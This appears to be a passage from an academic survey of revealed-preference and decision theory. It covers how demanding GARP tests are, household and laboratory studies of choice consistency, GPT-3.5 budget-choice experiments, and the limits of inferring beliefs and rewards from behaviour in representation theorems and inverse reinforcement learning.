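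The economist can conclude that she is irrational only by also assuming that the description includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Mamou thinks decision theory always makes this assumption. Maurice's preferences are irrational if home, Rome and the mountains are all that matter to him, but not if cowardice matters too. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and he can't use decision theory to work out which one is. Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to describe decisions, but doesn't develop it.

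Even a famous demonstration of irrationality depends on this assumption. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) described a disease that would kill 600 people. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But given a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most took the chance. The two choices are the same if only the number of survivors matters. Mamou points out that we can call the answers inconsistent only if we assume that people see "be saved" and "not die" as equivalent.

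Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory doesn't avoid the problem, even though its advice stays the same however finely we divide the possibilities. In his theory, the value of staying home is an average of its value with and without cowardice, weighted by their probabilities. With Maurice's numbers and equal probabilities, the average of 4 and 1 is 2.5, which would put staying home between Rome and the mountains and remove the circle. But Maurice knows what he is turning down, so he values staying home at 4 on one menu and 1 on the other. One could insist that he evaluate "staying home" without considering what it implies about him. Mamou replies that this would be a requirement about how to understand an offer, not a requirement of rationality.

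Schwarz thinks the disagreement between economists and philosophers is largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they need a utility function that depends on material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals in light of information, so their utility function covers everything the agent ultimately cares about. Any behaviour fits the philosophers' model. Schwarz thinks it should, because we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way.

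Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription doesn't remove the paradoxes, and that one eventually has to decide which is rational, the axiom or the choice. Schwarz could still call Maurice's fear of looking like a coward irrational, but he would be criticising what Maurice wants, which the three choices don't reveal.

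## How demanding the tests are and how people and language models do on them

Once an economist has settled what counts as the same good, a shopper's purchases can violate GARP, the condition they must meet to fit a utility function that rises with consumption. But the chance of a violation depends on the budgets as well as the shopper. Someone who pays no attention to what she buys may still pass, and some sets of budgets make a violation impossible.

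### Budgets that never cross

Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on the first day, when prices are (2, 1), and 25 on the second, when prices are (1, 2). Anything she could afford on the first day costs at most 20 on the second, so she can afford it then too. But any bundle that uses up her 25 on the second day would have cost at least 12.5 on the first, which is more than she had. Her second purchase is therefore revealed preferred to her first, but her first can't be revealed preferred to her second, so GARP holds whatever she buys.

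On a graph, her second budget line lies entirely outside her first. Two purchases can conflict only if their budget lines cross. Household records may contain few crossings if incomes grow quickly while relative prices hardly change.

### Passing by luck

Ann and Beth, the two shoppers from the earlier example, each had 10 to spend per day, at prices (2, 1) on the first day and (1, 2) on the second. The two days' budget lines cross where a shopper buys 3⅓ units of each good. On the first day they could buy up to 5 units of the first good. A bundle on that day's line was also affordable on the second day only if it contained at least 3⅓ units of the first good, which is true of one third of the line. Likewise, one third of the second day's line was affordable on the first day. Ann violated GARP because on both days she chose a bundle from the third that was also affordable on the other day.

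A shopper who picks a random point on each line, with every point equally likely, lands in the wrong third with probability 1/3 each day. She therefore violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Eight out of nine random shoppers pass, so Beth's success is only weak evidence that she was maximising anything.

The *power* of a test against random choice is the probability that a random chooser fails it. With many budgets this is too complicated to calculate by hand, so economists use a method Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. They simulate many shoppers who each pick a random point on every budget line, and count how many violate GARP. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, did this for an experiment with 25 budgets and found that 99.9% of the simulated shoppers failed.

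Reinhard Selten suggested in 1991 judging a theory by how often it is right minus how much it allows. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied this idea to GARP in 2011. Their measure is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible data that would pass, which Crawford and Tian call the area. For Ann and Beth's budgets the area is 8/9, so if 95% of people pass, the measure is only about 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. For the 25 budgets the area is about 0.001, so if only half of the people pass, the measure is about 0.5. A 50% pass rate on the 25 budgets is therefore much better evidence for the theory than a 95% pass rate on Ann and Beth's budgets.

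These methods treat carelessness as random choice, but a careless shopper might follow a habit instead. If she always spends half her money on each good without thinking about it, she passes the test however many budgets she is given, because her purchases maximise the utility function *a* × *b*.

### Random choosers and the law of demand

Gary Becker pointed out in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that people who choose at random still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, because prices still limit what they can afford. On Ann and Beth's first day the first good costs 2, so a random shopper buys between 0 and 5 units, 2.5 on average. On the second day it costs 1, so she buys between 0 and 10 units, 5 on average.

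The average bundles of a large crowd of random shoppers would be (2.5, 5) on the first day and (5, 2.5) on the second. Someone who maximised *a* × *b* would buy the same bundles. This is true at any other prices too, because the average is always the midpoint of the budget line. So the crowd's average purchases satisfy GARP, even on the 25 budgets where almost every member of the crowd fails. Neither a downward-sloping demand curve nor an average that passes GARP is therefore evidence that any individual has a utility function. We have to test each person's record separately.

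### Why more goods make the test weaker

Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, a large enough number of goods makes GARP easier to satisfy. In their two-budget example, adding a third good raises the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP from 82% to 95%.

We can see why by adding goods to Ann and Beth's shop. Suppose half the goods cost 2 on the first day and 1 on the second, and the other half cost 1 and then 2. A shopper can afford her first-day bundle on the second day only if she spent at least two thirds of her money on the goods that became cheaper. To violate GARP, she must do this and then spend at least two thirds of her money on the other goods on the second day. The table gives the chances of a violation for a shopper who is equally likely to divide her money in any possible way.

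| Number of goods | Chance of spending two thirds or more on the relevant half, on one day | Chance of violating GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

There are many more ways to spread money thinly over 20 goods than to concentrate it on ten of them, just as 20 coin tosses are much more likely to give about ten heads than 18.

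Crawford and Tian's main theorem covers any fixed number *T* of purchases and makes two assumptions about prices, which they measure relative to the shopper's income. First, the ratio of a good's prices on two occasions stays within fixed limits, however many goods there are. Second, relative prices continue to differ between occasions as the number of goods grows. If *A* is the share of possible data on *K* goods that satisfies GARP, then

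*A* ≥ 1 − *C*e^(−*cK*),

where *C* is the number of different circles that *T* purchases could form, and *c* is a positive number that depends on how prices vary. The share that passes therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as *K* increases.

The proof uses the fact that every circle includes at least one step where the shopper turned down a bundle she could afford, even though prices were higher on average than on the occasion when she bought it. She could afford it only if it consisted mostly of goods whose prices were not higher. When there are many goods, very few of the possible bundles are so lopsided.

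The formula gives little information about small numbers of goods, because *C* is already about 1.1 million for ten purchases. A second proof, based on the Afriat inequalities, replaces that number with 90. Adding a good doesn't always weaken the test. If Ann and Beth's shop adds one good whose price is the same on both days, a random shopper still fails with probability 1/9.

The effect is large in Crawford and Tian's simulations, which use prices that vary about as much as those 2,100 Denver-area households paid between 1993 and 1995. With ten purchases and nine or more goods, more than 90% of random choices pass. Even with 50 purchases, 95% pass when there are 20 goods. A household that buys dozens of different products will therefore probably satisfy GARP however it chooses.

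Economists can make the test harder to pass by assuming that goods fall into groups and that a shopper's preferences within one group don't depend on what they buy from the others. In a simulation with 24 goods and ten purchases, almost all random choices passed the ordinary test, but at most 7% passed when the test assumed six groups of four goods. However, someone who fails the harder test may still have a utility function that doesn't group the goods this way.

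### A test on a Dutch panel

Most experiments avoid the problem by using only two goods. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) drew its participants from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. According to Choi and colleagues' 2013 working paper, 1,182 adults each made 25 choices on a computer. For each choice, they clicked on a budget line to divide points between two accounts with different prices. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that counted, and each point in that account was worth €0.25. At the end, the computer selected one of the 25 rounds and paid out the result.

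The average efficiency index (CCEI) was 0.881, where 1 is full consistency. It was 3.3 percentage points lower for low-income than for high-income people, 2.6 points lower for less educated people, 2.4 points lower for women than for men, and 5.1 points lower for older than for younger people.

An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and family circumstances. The main estimate, 18%, came from 517 households and used the index of whoever managed the household's finances. It changed little when Choi and colleagues also allowed for income in earlier years. They conclude that the experiment measures decision-making ability that matters outside the laboratory. But the study found only a correlation, so some other trait, such as patience with tedious tasks, could explain both the consistency and the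 wealth.

Averages from different experiments are hard to compare, because adding a budget to a test can lower a person's index but never raise it. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley faced 50 budgets instead of 25, and 60 of them still scored above 0.95. In another experiment, with 50 budgets and three goods, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) found in *GARP-EFM* that only 20 of the 154 participants satisfied GARP and that the average index was 0.870. They also cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that the index depends heavily on how researchers set up the measurement.

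### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

If the index measures a general ability, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also shop consistently. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. (This is not the Chen who tested GPT, but the two papers share three co-authors.) They had records of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases for 24 consecutive months, and 1,055 of the customers took part in an experiment. Each divided tokens between two accounts 22 times, much as the Dutch participants did, but with 11 options each time.

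| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Share who satisfied GARP | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Share who did clearly better than a shuffled record | 77% | 23% |

The averages were almost the same, but a person's two scores were not significantly correlated. Knowing that someone chose consistently in the experiment doesn't help us predict whether she shopped consistently.

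The last row of the table compares each person's real record with randomly shuffled versions of it. Chen and colleagues shuffled the shares of money she had spent on each good among her budgets 10,000 times and calculated the index each time. They counted her as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records scored higher than her real one. Most people met this standard in the experiment, but fewer than a quarter did in the supermarket, despite the similar averages. The standard is hard to meet for someone who divides her money in nearly the same way every month, since shuffling barely changes her record.

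Scores within each setting were more closely related. In a second experiment, 302 customers chose between risky accounts, divided money between themselves and a stranger, and bought ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. In the supermarket, the correlations between different kinds of food or different years were all below 0.2, and one was slightly negative.

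One explanation is that consistency is partly a separate skill in each setting. But supermarket data are also harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues calculated the price of meat by dividing what a customer's meat cost at shelf prices by its weight, so the price appears to rise if she switches from cheap cuts to expensive ones. Her tastes may also have changed over two years. Either could make a sensible shopper look inconsistent. Still, the result makes it harder to treat the Dutch scores as a measure of a general ability to choose well, although buying meat has little in common with managing savings.

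### Budget tasks for language models

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave similar tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model did each version 100 times and satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of those runs, depending on the version. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States.

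The table shows the average index in each version. In the third column of numbers, the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. In the last column, the model had to pick one of 11 options from the budget line.

| Goods | People, standard format | GPT-3.5, standard format | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
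| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in the standard format, but rewording the prices without changing the budgets lowered its score considerably. People's scores also fell when the format changed, but by less. A utility function over amounts of meat and tomatoes does not depend on how a prompt states their prices, so the near-perfect scores apply only to the model's behaviour under one kind of prompt.

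The model scored about the same whether the prompt told it to act as a young child, an elderly person, a woman, a man, or someone with only an elementary school education, although the human participants' scores did vary with such characteristics. Assigned professions may matter more. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Wen (2025) found that a model satisfies GARP substantially less often when told to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

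GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and later models may do better. Andrews mentions a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in language models, but far fewer when the models reasoned more before answering. Researchers also still use tasks with two goods. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes 25 rounds of the risk and stranger tasks for four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

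### Andrews on better tests for language models

Andrews, an economist, proposes using GARP to evaluate and train AI systems. A developer would have a model choose from many budgets, calculate its efficiency index, and penalise it by the amount the index falls short of 1. Nobody would have to specify the correct answers, because GARP requires only that the answers be consistent with one another.

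Andrews accepts that the GPT-3.5 experiment had enough power for its purpose, but notes that it used two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. A test with two goods can't detect someone whose choices conflict only in cycles of three or more choices. He expects richer settings to be more demanding, and data from a language model are cheap to collect.

Crawford and Tian's theorem suggests that a random chooser becomes more likely to pass if a "richer" test has more goods but the same number of budgets. To keep the test demanding, a developer who adds goods would also have to add budgets, and choose ones that cross often. But a language model's mistakes are probably not uniformly random. A model that can handle two goods might make systematic errors with five, so a test with five goods could reveal more about the model than the test's power against random choice suggests.

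Andrews's own results are mathematical. The first concerns a flaw in the efficiency index, which can equal 1 even when purchases violate GARP. Suppose a shopper buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) one day and (2, 6) at prices (1, 2) the next. On the first day both bundles cost 10, so (4, 2) is revealed preferred to (2, 6). On the second day she spent 14 when (4, 2) would have cost 8, so (2, 6) is strictly revealed preferred to (4, 2). This violates GARP, but the conflict disappears if we reduce her first budget by any amount, however small, so her index is 1.

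Andrews proves that such coincidences have probability zero under three conditions:

- The tester draws each set of prices independently from a continuous range, with incomes that don't depend on them.
- Each choice depends only on the prices and income in that round.
- The chooser always spends everything.

An index of 1 then means that the purchases satisfy GARP. Prices rounded to whole numbers don't meet the first condition, and a language model may not meet the second if it can see its earlier answers.

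His second result concerns choices between assets that pay out in different circumstances. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito had found an exact condition for a finite record of such choices to fit expected utility, with the chooser's own probabilities and a concave utility function for money. Andrews constructs an index that equals 1 if and only if the record meets this condition, and shows how to calculate the index efficiently. He knows of no tests that apply conditions of this kind to data from language models.

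He also recommends giving the model one role throughout each test, since a retired teacher and a hedge fund manager need not have the same preferences. But he would count it as a violation if rephrasing a question changed the model's answer. Both are decisions about what counts as the same chooser or the same option.

### What a high index leaves open

A high index on a demanding set of budgets is good evidence that the choices were not random, and it means that some rising utility function comes close to fitting them. But that function need not describe anything worth wanting, and Andrews warns that the beliefs and goals that fit a perfectly coherent model "could both be terrible".

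For a simpler example, someone in the Dutch experiment who always puts all her points in the first account satisfies GARP perfectly, because her choices maximise the amount in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing the second. If the first account's price is 2, the second's is 1, and she has 10 to spend, she takes an even chance of 5 points when she could have had an even chance of 10.

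Choi and colleagues detect this by adding a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the two accounts' prices and amounts swapped. The swap makes no difference to someone who cares only about her chances of winning various amounts. This shopper's mirror image puts all her points in the second account at prices (1, 2). She then spends 10 on each of the bundles (5, 0) and (0, 5) when the other costs only 5, so her index falls from 1 to 0.5. Adding the mirror images lowered the average index across all participants from 0.881 to 0.733. Many choices that nearly fit some utility function therefore don't fit one that treats the two accounts alike.

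An index of 1 also doesn't show how the chooser made her choices. Choi and colleagues note that people may satisfy GARP because they use a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem, in which case the preferences we infer may not be their own.

The results for GPT-3.5 could have a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues estimated its utility functions in the standard format, and for all four pairs of goods the estimates were close to √*a* + √*b*, whether the goods were meat and tomatoes or money for itself and money for a stranger. The estimates for people varied much more between tasks.

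An easy way to maximise √*a* + √*b* in these tasks is to divide the points in proportion to the quoted exchange rates. If one point buys 2 units of meat or 3 units of tomatoes, the best choice is to spend 40 points on meat and 60 on tomatoes. A program that did only this would score 1 at any prices, without comparing any bundles. If the prompt gave the price of each unit instead, the program would have to convert the numbers first, and might get them wrong. The index depends only on the answers, and Chen and colleagues didn't investigate how GPT-3.5 produced them, so we don't know whether the model did anything like this.

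## Many utilities, beliefs and decision rules fit the same behaviour

A proof that some utility function fits an agent's choices doesn't show that only one does. Choices *identify* a utility function if no other function fits them, apart from changes of scale and zero point. Beth's purchases don't identify hers, since we could have built it with a different λ₃. A café customer's choices don't identify one either if they show only that coffee's utility is between 0.2 and 0.4. Observing more choices would narrow the possibilities in both cases. But however many choices we observe, an agent with different beliefs, a different decision rule or even the opposite goals could have made all of them.

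### Trading beliefs against desires

Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it stays dry might think rain is more likely than not, which is how Savage's theorem represents her preference. Or she might consider the two equally likely but value money more when it rains, because she would need a taxi.

Offering her more bets cannot separate her probabilities from her utilities, because her choices depend only on the product of each outcome's utility and the probability of the state in which it occurs. Suppose one agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each and has a utility function *u*. Another gives rain 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, and her utility for any outcome is 3/4 *u* in the rain and 3/2 *u* in dry weather. Both agents make the same choices, because 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 both equal 1/2.

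The table shows how the two agents value two tickets. Ticket A yields an outcome with *u* = 10 if it rains and *u* = 0 if it doesn't. Ticket B yields an outcome with *u* = 4 either way.

| Agent | Expected utility of ticket A | Expected utility of ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain 1/2, dry 1/2 | 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5 | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 4 = 4 |
| Rain 2/3, dry 1/3 | 2/3 × 7.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 5 | 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4 |

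*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general method. Let *p* be the original probabilities and *c* any other probabilities that are above zero wherever *p* is. If we multiply the utilities in each state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*c*(*s*), every act keeps its expected utility. We could therefore give rain a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 and still predict the same choices.

A utility function that varies with the state in this way is *state-dependent*. Savage gets unique probabilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Choices can't confirm this assumption. The agent who gives rain a probability of 2/3 has the same preferences as the other agent. If those preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, the theorem assigns her a probability of 1/2, which she doesn't hold. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision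 Theory* that the standard theorems misdescribe anyone with state-dependent utilities, which arguably includes most people.

Savage could try to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "$100 when it is raining and I need a taxi" and "$100 when it is dry and I don't" are different prizes. But his theorem requires preferences among all assignments of outcomes to states, including one that gives her the first prize in dry weather, which nobody could offer her, as with Maurice's extra options.

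### Changing the decision rule

Even if utilities are the same in every state, the probabilities are unique only for an agent who maximises expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who follows a different decision rule.

In Zynda's example, the agent's degree of belief in an event *E* is *b*(*E*) = 9*p*(*E*) + 1, where *p* is the probability from the usual theorem. An impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. If a coin is fair, heads and tails get 5.5 each. Probabilities of heads and tails would add up to the number for a certain event, but these add up to 11. To value an act, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by her degree of belief in the event that yields it, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the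 results:

(9*p*(*E*) + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*p*(*E*)*u*.

The total for each act is nine times its expected utility, so she ranks all acts exactly as an expected utility maximiser would.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives another example, which is harder to dismiss as the same beliefs measured on another scale. It uses rank-dependent utility, a theory in which a risk function converts degrees of belief into the weights that good outcomes receive. Suppose someone's degree of belief in every event is the square of the usual probability, so she gives heads and tails 0.25 each. Her risk function takes the square root, which restores the weight on a prize for heads to 0.5. She chooses like an expected utility maximiser who gives heads and tails 0.5 each, because her risk-seeking attitude offsets her lower degrees of belief.

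### Which differences are real

Whether these agents really differ depends on what beliefs are. *Constructivists* think preferences are basic, and that probabilities and utilities only summarise them. For a constructivist, the timid gambler and the ordinary one are the same agent under two descriptions. *Realists* think beliefs are psychological states that help cause preferences, so two agents could have the same preferences but different beliefs.

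The philosopher Alan Hájek used Zynda's example to ask why we should favour the representation that uses probabilities. He answers the objection that the rival numbers express the same beliefs by saying that a non-additive function is not a probability function. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that this shows a difference in belief only if beliefs have just one correct numerical representation. The same belief might be 0.5 on one scale and 5.5 on another, just as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The paper defends a version of realism on which Zynda's numbers describe the same beliefs as the usual probabilities, but the timid gambler and the agent with state-dependent utilities have a different psychology from the ordinary agent, even though their choices don't reveal the difference.

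Zynda's own, more drastic answer, as Meacham and Weisberg describe it, is that the only real features of someone's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits her preferences. She can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that facts about how much more likely she thinks something is explain too much to give up. You wouldn't hesitate over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might think longer if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A plausible reason is that your degrees of belief in the last two claims are close together. If utilities can depend on the state, her preferences don't even fix which outcome she thinks more likely, since the same preferences could fit a probability of rain of either 0.9 or 0.1.

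### Whether the theorem describes a mind

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that we can't infer someone's beliefs and desires from a representation theorem at all. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and thinks he knows how, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because the theorem depends only on his preferences, it still assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

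The reply that no mind could work like that needs a claim about how minds produce preferences, which the theorem doesn't contain. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no such claim will help. If it is an empirical claim about real people, the evidence is against it, because people violate the axioms and other theories predict their choices better. Restricting it to people who satisfy the axioms avoids that evidence but leaves no evidence for it. If it is instead a definition, so that "belief" and "utility" just mean the functions in the theorem, then anyone who violates the axioms has no beliefs or utilities. Anyone who does have them maximises expected utility automatically, so advice to maximise it would be pointless.

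In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Hájek raised a related objection using the example of a Zen monk who is indifferent between all things but still has opinions about the landscape in front of him. Savage excludes such an agent by requiring agents to prefer some act to another. Without that requirement, a constant utility function fits the monk's preferences when combined with any probabilities, so we can't infer his beliefs from his preferences.

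A defender could say that the monk's beliefs consist in how he would bet if he wanted the prize. That may be a good way to measure them, but a monk who came to care about prizes might change his opinions too. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring belief and desire from justifying decision theory's claims about what rational belief and desire are like. Representation theorems face a similar difficulty in justifying those claims. Meacham and Weisberg describe Jones, who would maximise expected utility by drinking the whisky in front of him but prefers to pour it down the sink. If the axioms are the only standard, he has done nothing wrong, since his preferences might be those of a puritan who maximises expected utility.

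The philosopher David Christensen tried to connect preferences to probabilistic beliefs with a norm instead of a claim about psychology. Under his norm, if you think rain is more likely than snow, you should prefer a prize if it rains to the same prize if it snows. He argued that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can obey this norm only if her beliefs are probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg answer with a counterexample in which they replace each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, and a probability of 1 with infinity. An event with probability 0 then gets −1, and one with probability 0.5 gets 0. The new numbers put events in the same order as the old ones, so they satisfy Christensen's norm just as well, even though they aren't probabilities.

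Constructivists can accept all this, because they never claimed to describe a separate state of mind. For them, the Holmes example doesn't describe two possible minds with the same preferences. But then they can't say that Holmes keeps Adler safe because he wants to, if that means a desire caused his preference.

### One portfolio and many rules

The decision rules described so far agree about every choice. If an observer sees only one choice, even rules that often disagree can be impossible to tell apart.

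Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel (2018), in *Rationalizing Investors Choice*, consider an investor who decides how much money she will have in each possible state of the market on a future date. They assume that she cares only about the probability of ending up with each sum, and that her preferences respect *first-order stochastic dominance*, meaning that she never prefers one investment to another that gives at least as good a chance of exceeding every sum. Cumulative prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's revised account of how people handle risk, meets these conditions, as do several other rivals to expected utility. Whichever of these rules she follows, her best portfolio is also best for some expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function for money.

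A small example shows how to construct the function. Suppose the market has three equally likely states, and she can buy claims now that each pay $1 if a particular state occurs. With $19, she buys the following portfolio.

| State | Price of $1 in that state | Payoff she buys | Utility of the last dollar | Utility of the last dollar, divided by its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $10 | 5 | 10 |
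| 2 | $0.30 | $20 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | $0.20 | $40 | 2 | 10 |

The utility function rises by 5 for each dollar up to $10, by 3 for each dollar from there to $20, by 2 for each dollar from there to $40, and not at all after that. We can ignore the probabilities because they are equal. Every dollar she has spent gives at least 10 units of utility. Another dollar spent would give 6 units in state 1, about 6.7 in state 2 and none in state 3. Moving money from one state to another would therefore lower her expected utility.

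The construction works because her payoffs are highest where they are cheapest. If she instead bought $40 in state 1 and $10 in state 3, she would pay $28 for the same chances of the same sums that she could get for $19, and she could have spent the other $9 on higher payoffs. A portfolio like that would refute the hypothesis, so expected utility doesn't fit every portfolio.

Many concave utility functions fit the three-state portfolio. When the market has a continuous range of states and prices, Bernard and colleagues recover a single function, apart from its scale and zero point. But this is the function an expected utility maximiser would need in order to choose the same portfolio, and the real investor may follow another rule. She might even take risks to avoid losses, which no one with a concave utility function would do. Bernard and colleagues don't want to discard the rival theories,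 whose main purpose is to compare gambles. Several choices together can still distinguish the rules, as Allais's two choices do.

### Inferring a reward from optimal behaviour

The same problem arises for AI researchers who want a machine to learn what someone wants by watching her. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy. Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the agent's real reward function may not be the one with the widest margin.

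Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later divided the remaining ambiguity into two kinds, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The first kind is harmless, because it concerns only the scale and zero point of the rewards. The second comes from watching the agent in too few environments. If a household robot always goes to the kitchen, it might be seeking light or warmth, and we could find out by moving the heater to the attic. Amin and Singh showed that an observer can remove the second kind by seeing the best policy in a whole class of environments that covers every way actions could change the state.

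Mistakes can also help reveal an agent's values, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes the agent makes. Many methods assume that an agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If she takes tea over coffee 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, or *e*², so she values tea 2 units more than coffee. If she were a perfect maximiser, she would always take tea, and we would learn only that she values it more.

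An observer who is wrong about the kind of mistakes a person makes will infer the wrong values. Suppose someone sincerely wants to skip dessert but orders it every evening. An observer who assumes she makes only random mistakes will conclude that she values dessert highly. To avoid this error, the observer must infer both what she wants and how her wants lead to her actions.

### When the agent may be irrational

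Mindermann and Armstrong call the second of these a *planner*, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes as well as her good sense. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy.

The café customer takes tea whenever it is available, and coffee if the alternative is water. Three very different pairs are compatible with this.

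| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Reward for water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Takes tea if possible, otherwise coffee, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The customer in the second row dislikes tea the most and always chooses the drink she likes least. The customer in the third row has no preference among the drinks. All three customers make the same choice from any given menu.

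Mindermann and Armstrong prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. An observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore still can't rule out any reward function. Observing her in new environments doesn't help, because someone who minimises the negative of a reward function acts everywhere like someone who maximises the original. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are part of her behaviour. If she says she likes tea, a planner that makes her act against her wishes could also make her speak against them.

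This matters for a machine that tries to help her. Its *regret* under a reward function is how far the total reward from its policy falls short of the best possible total. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that her behaviour can't rule out gives it at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

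### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out the second and third customers, even if they seem far-fetched. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. They show that, by this measure, simplicity favours the wrong pairs, or at least doesn't count much against them.

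Suppose the shortest program for the intended pair, which correctly describes what a person wants and how she goes wrong, is a million characters long. With a few more characters, the program can apply the planner to the reward function to get her policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a planner that always returns it, and we can add a reward of zero. If these additions take 100 characters, the program for the pair with zero reward is at most 1,000,100 characters long. The same reasoning works for a perfect maximiser of the reward function Shah used, which gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and for a perfect minimiser of its negative. The programs for these three pairs are therefore always close to the shortest possible.

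A pair with the opposite goals is also about as simple as the intended pair. We can negate the rewards and have the planner reverse the sign again before it uses them. The policy is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair and everything else takes millions of characters. Even a slight difference in length can matter a lot. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, a pair that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely, but the intended pair is not guaranteed to be the shorter one.

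Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the three simple pairs, because it would have to specify each bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the planner would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of Allais's choices were rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. If these judgements contain information that isn't in the behaviour, a program for the intended pair must be longer than one that only reproduces the behaviour. A short theory of human irrationality would refute the conjecture, but Mindermann and Armstrong note that people have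 looked for one for thousands of years.

People still work out what others want, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. For instance, it might assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which rules out the customer who hates tea. The assumption doesn't have to describe every bias in advance. Mindermann and Armstrong call one attempt promising. It first treats an agent as noisily rational, then adjusts the planner to fit her systematic mistakes. But this attempt starts by assuming that the planner tends to choose what the agent wants, and her behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

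## Judging a fitted utility function by brevity and prediction

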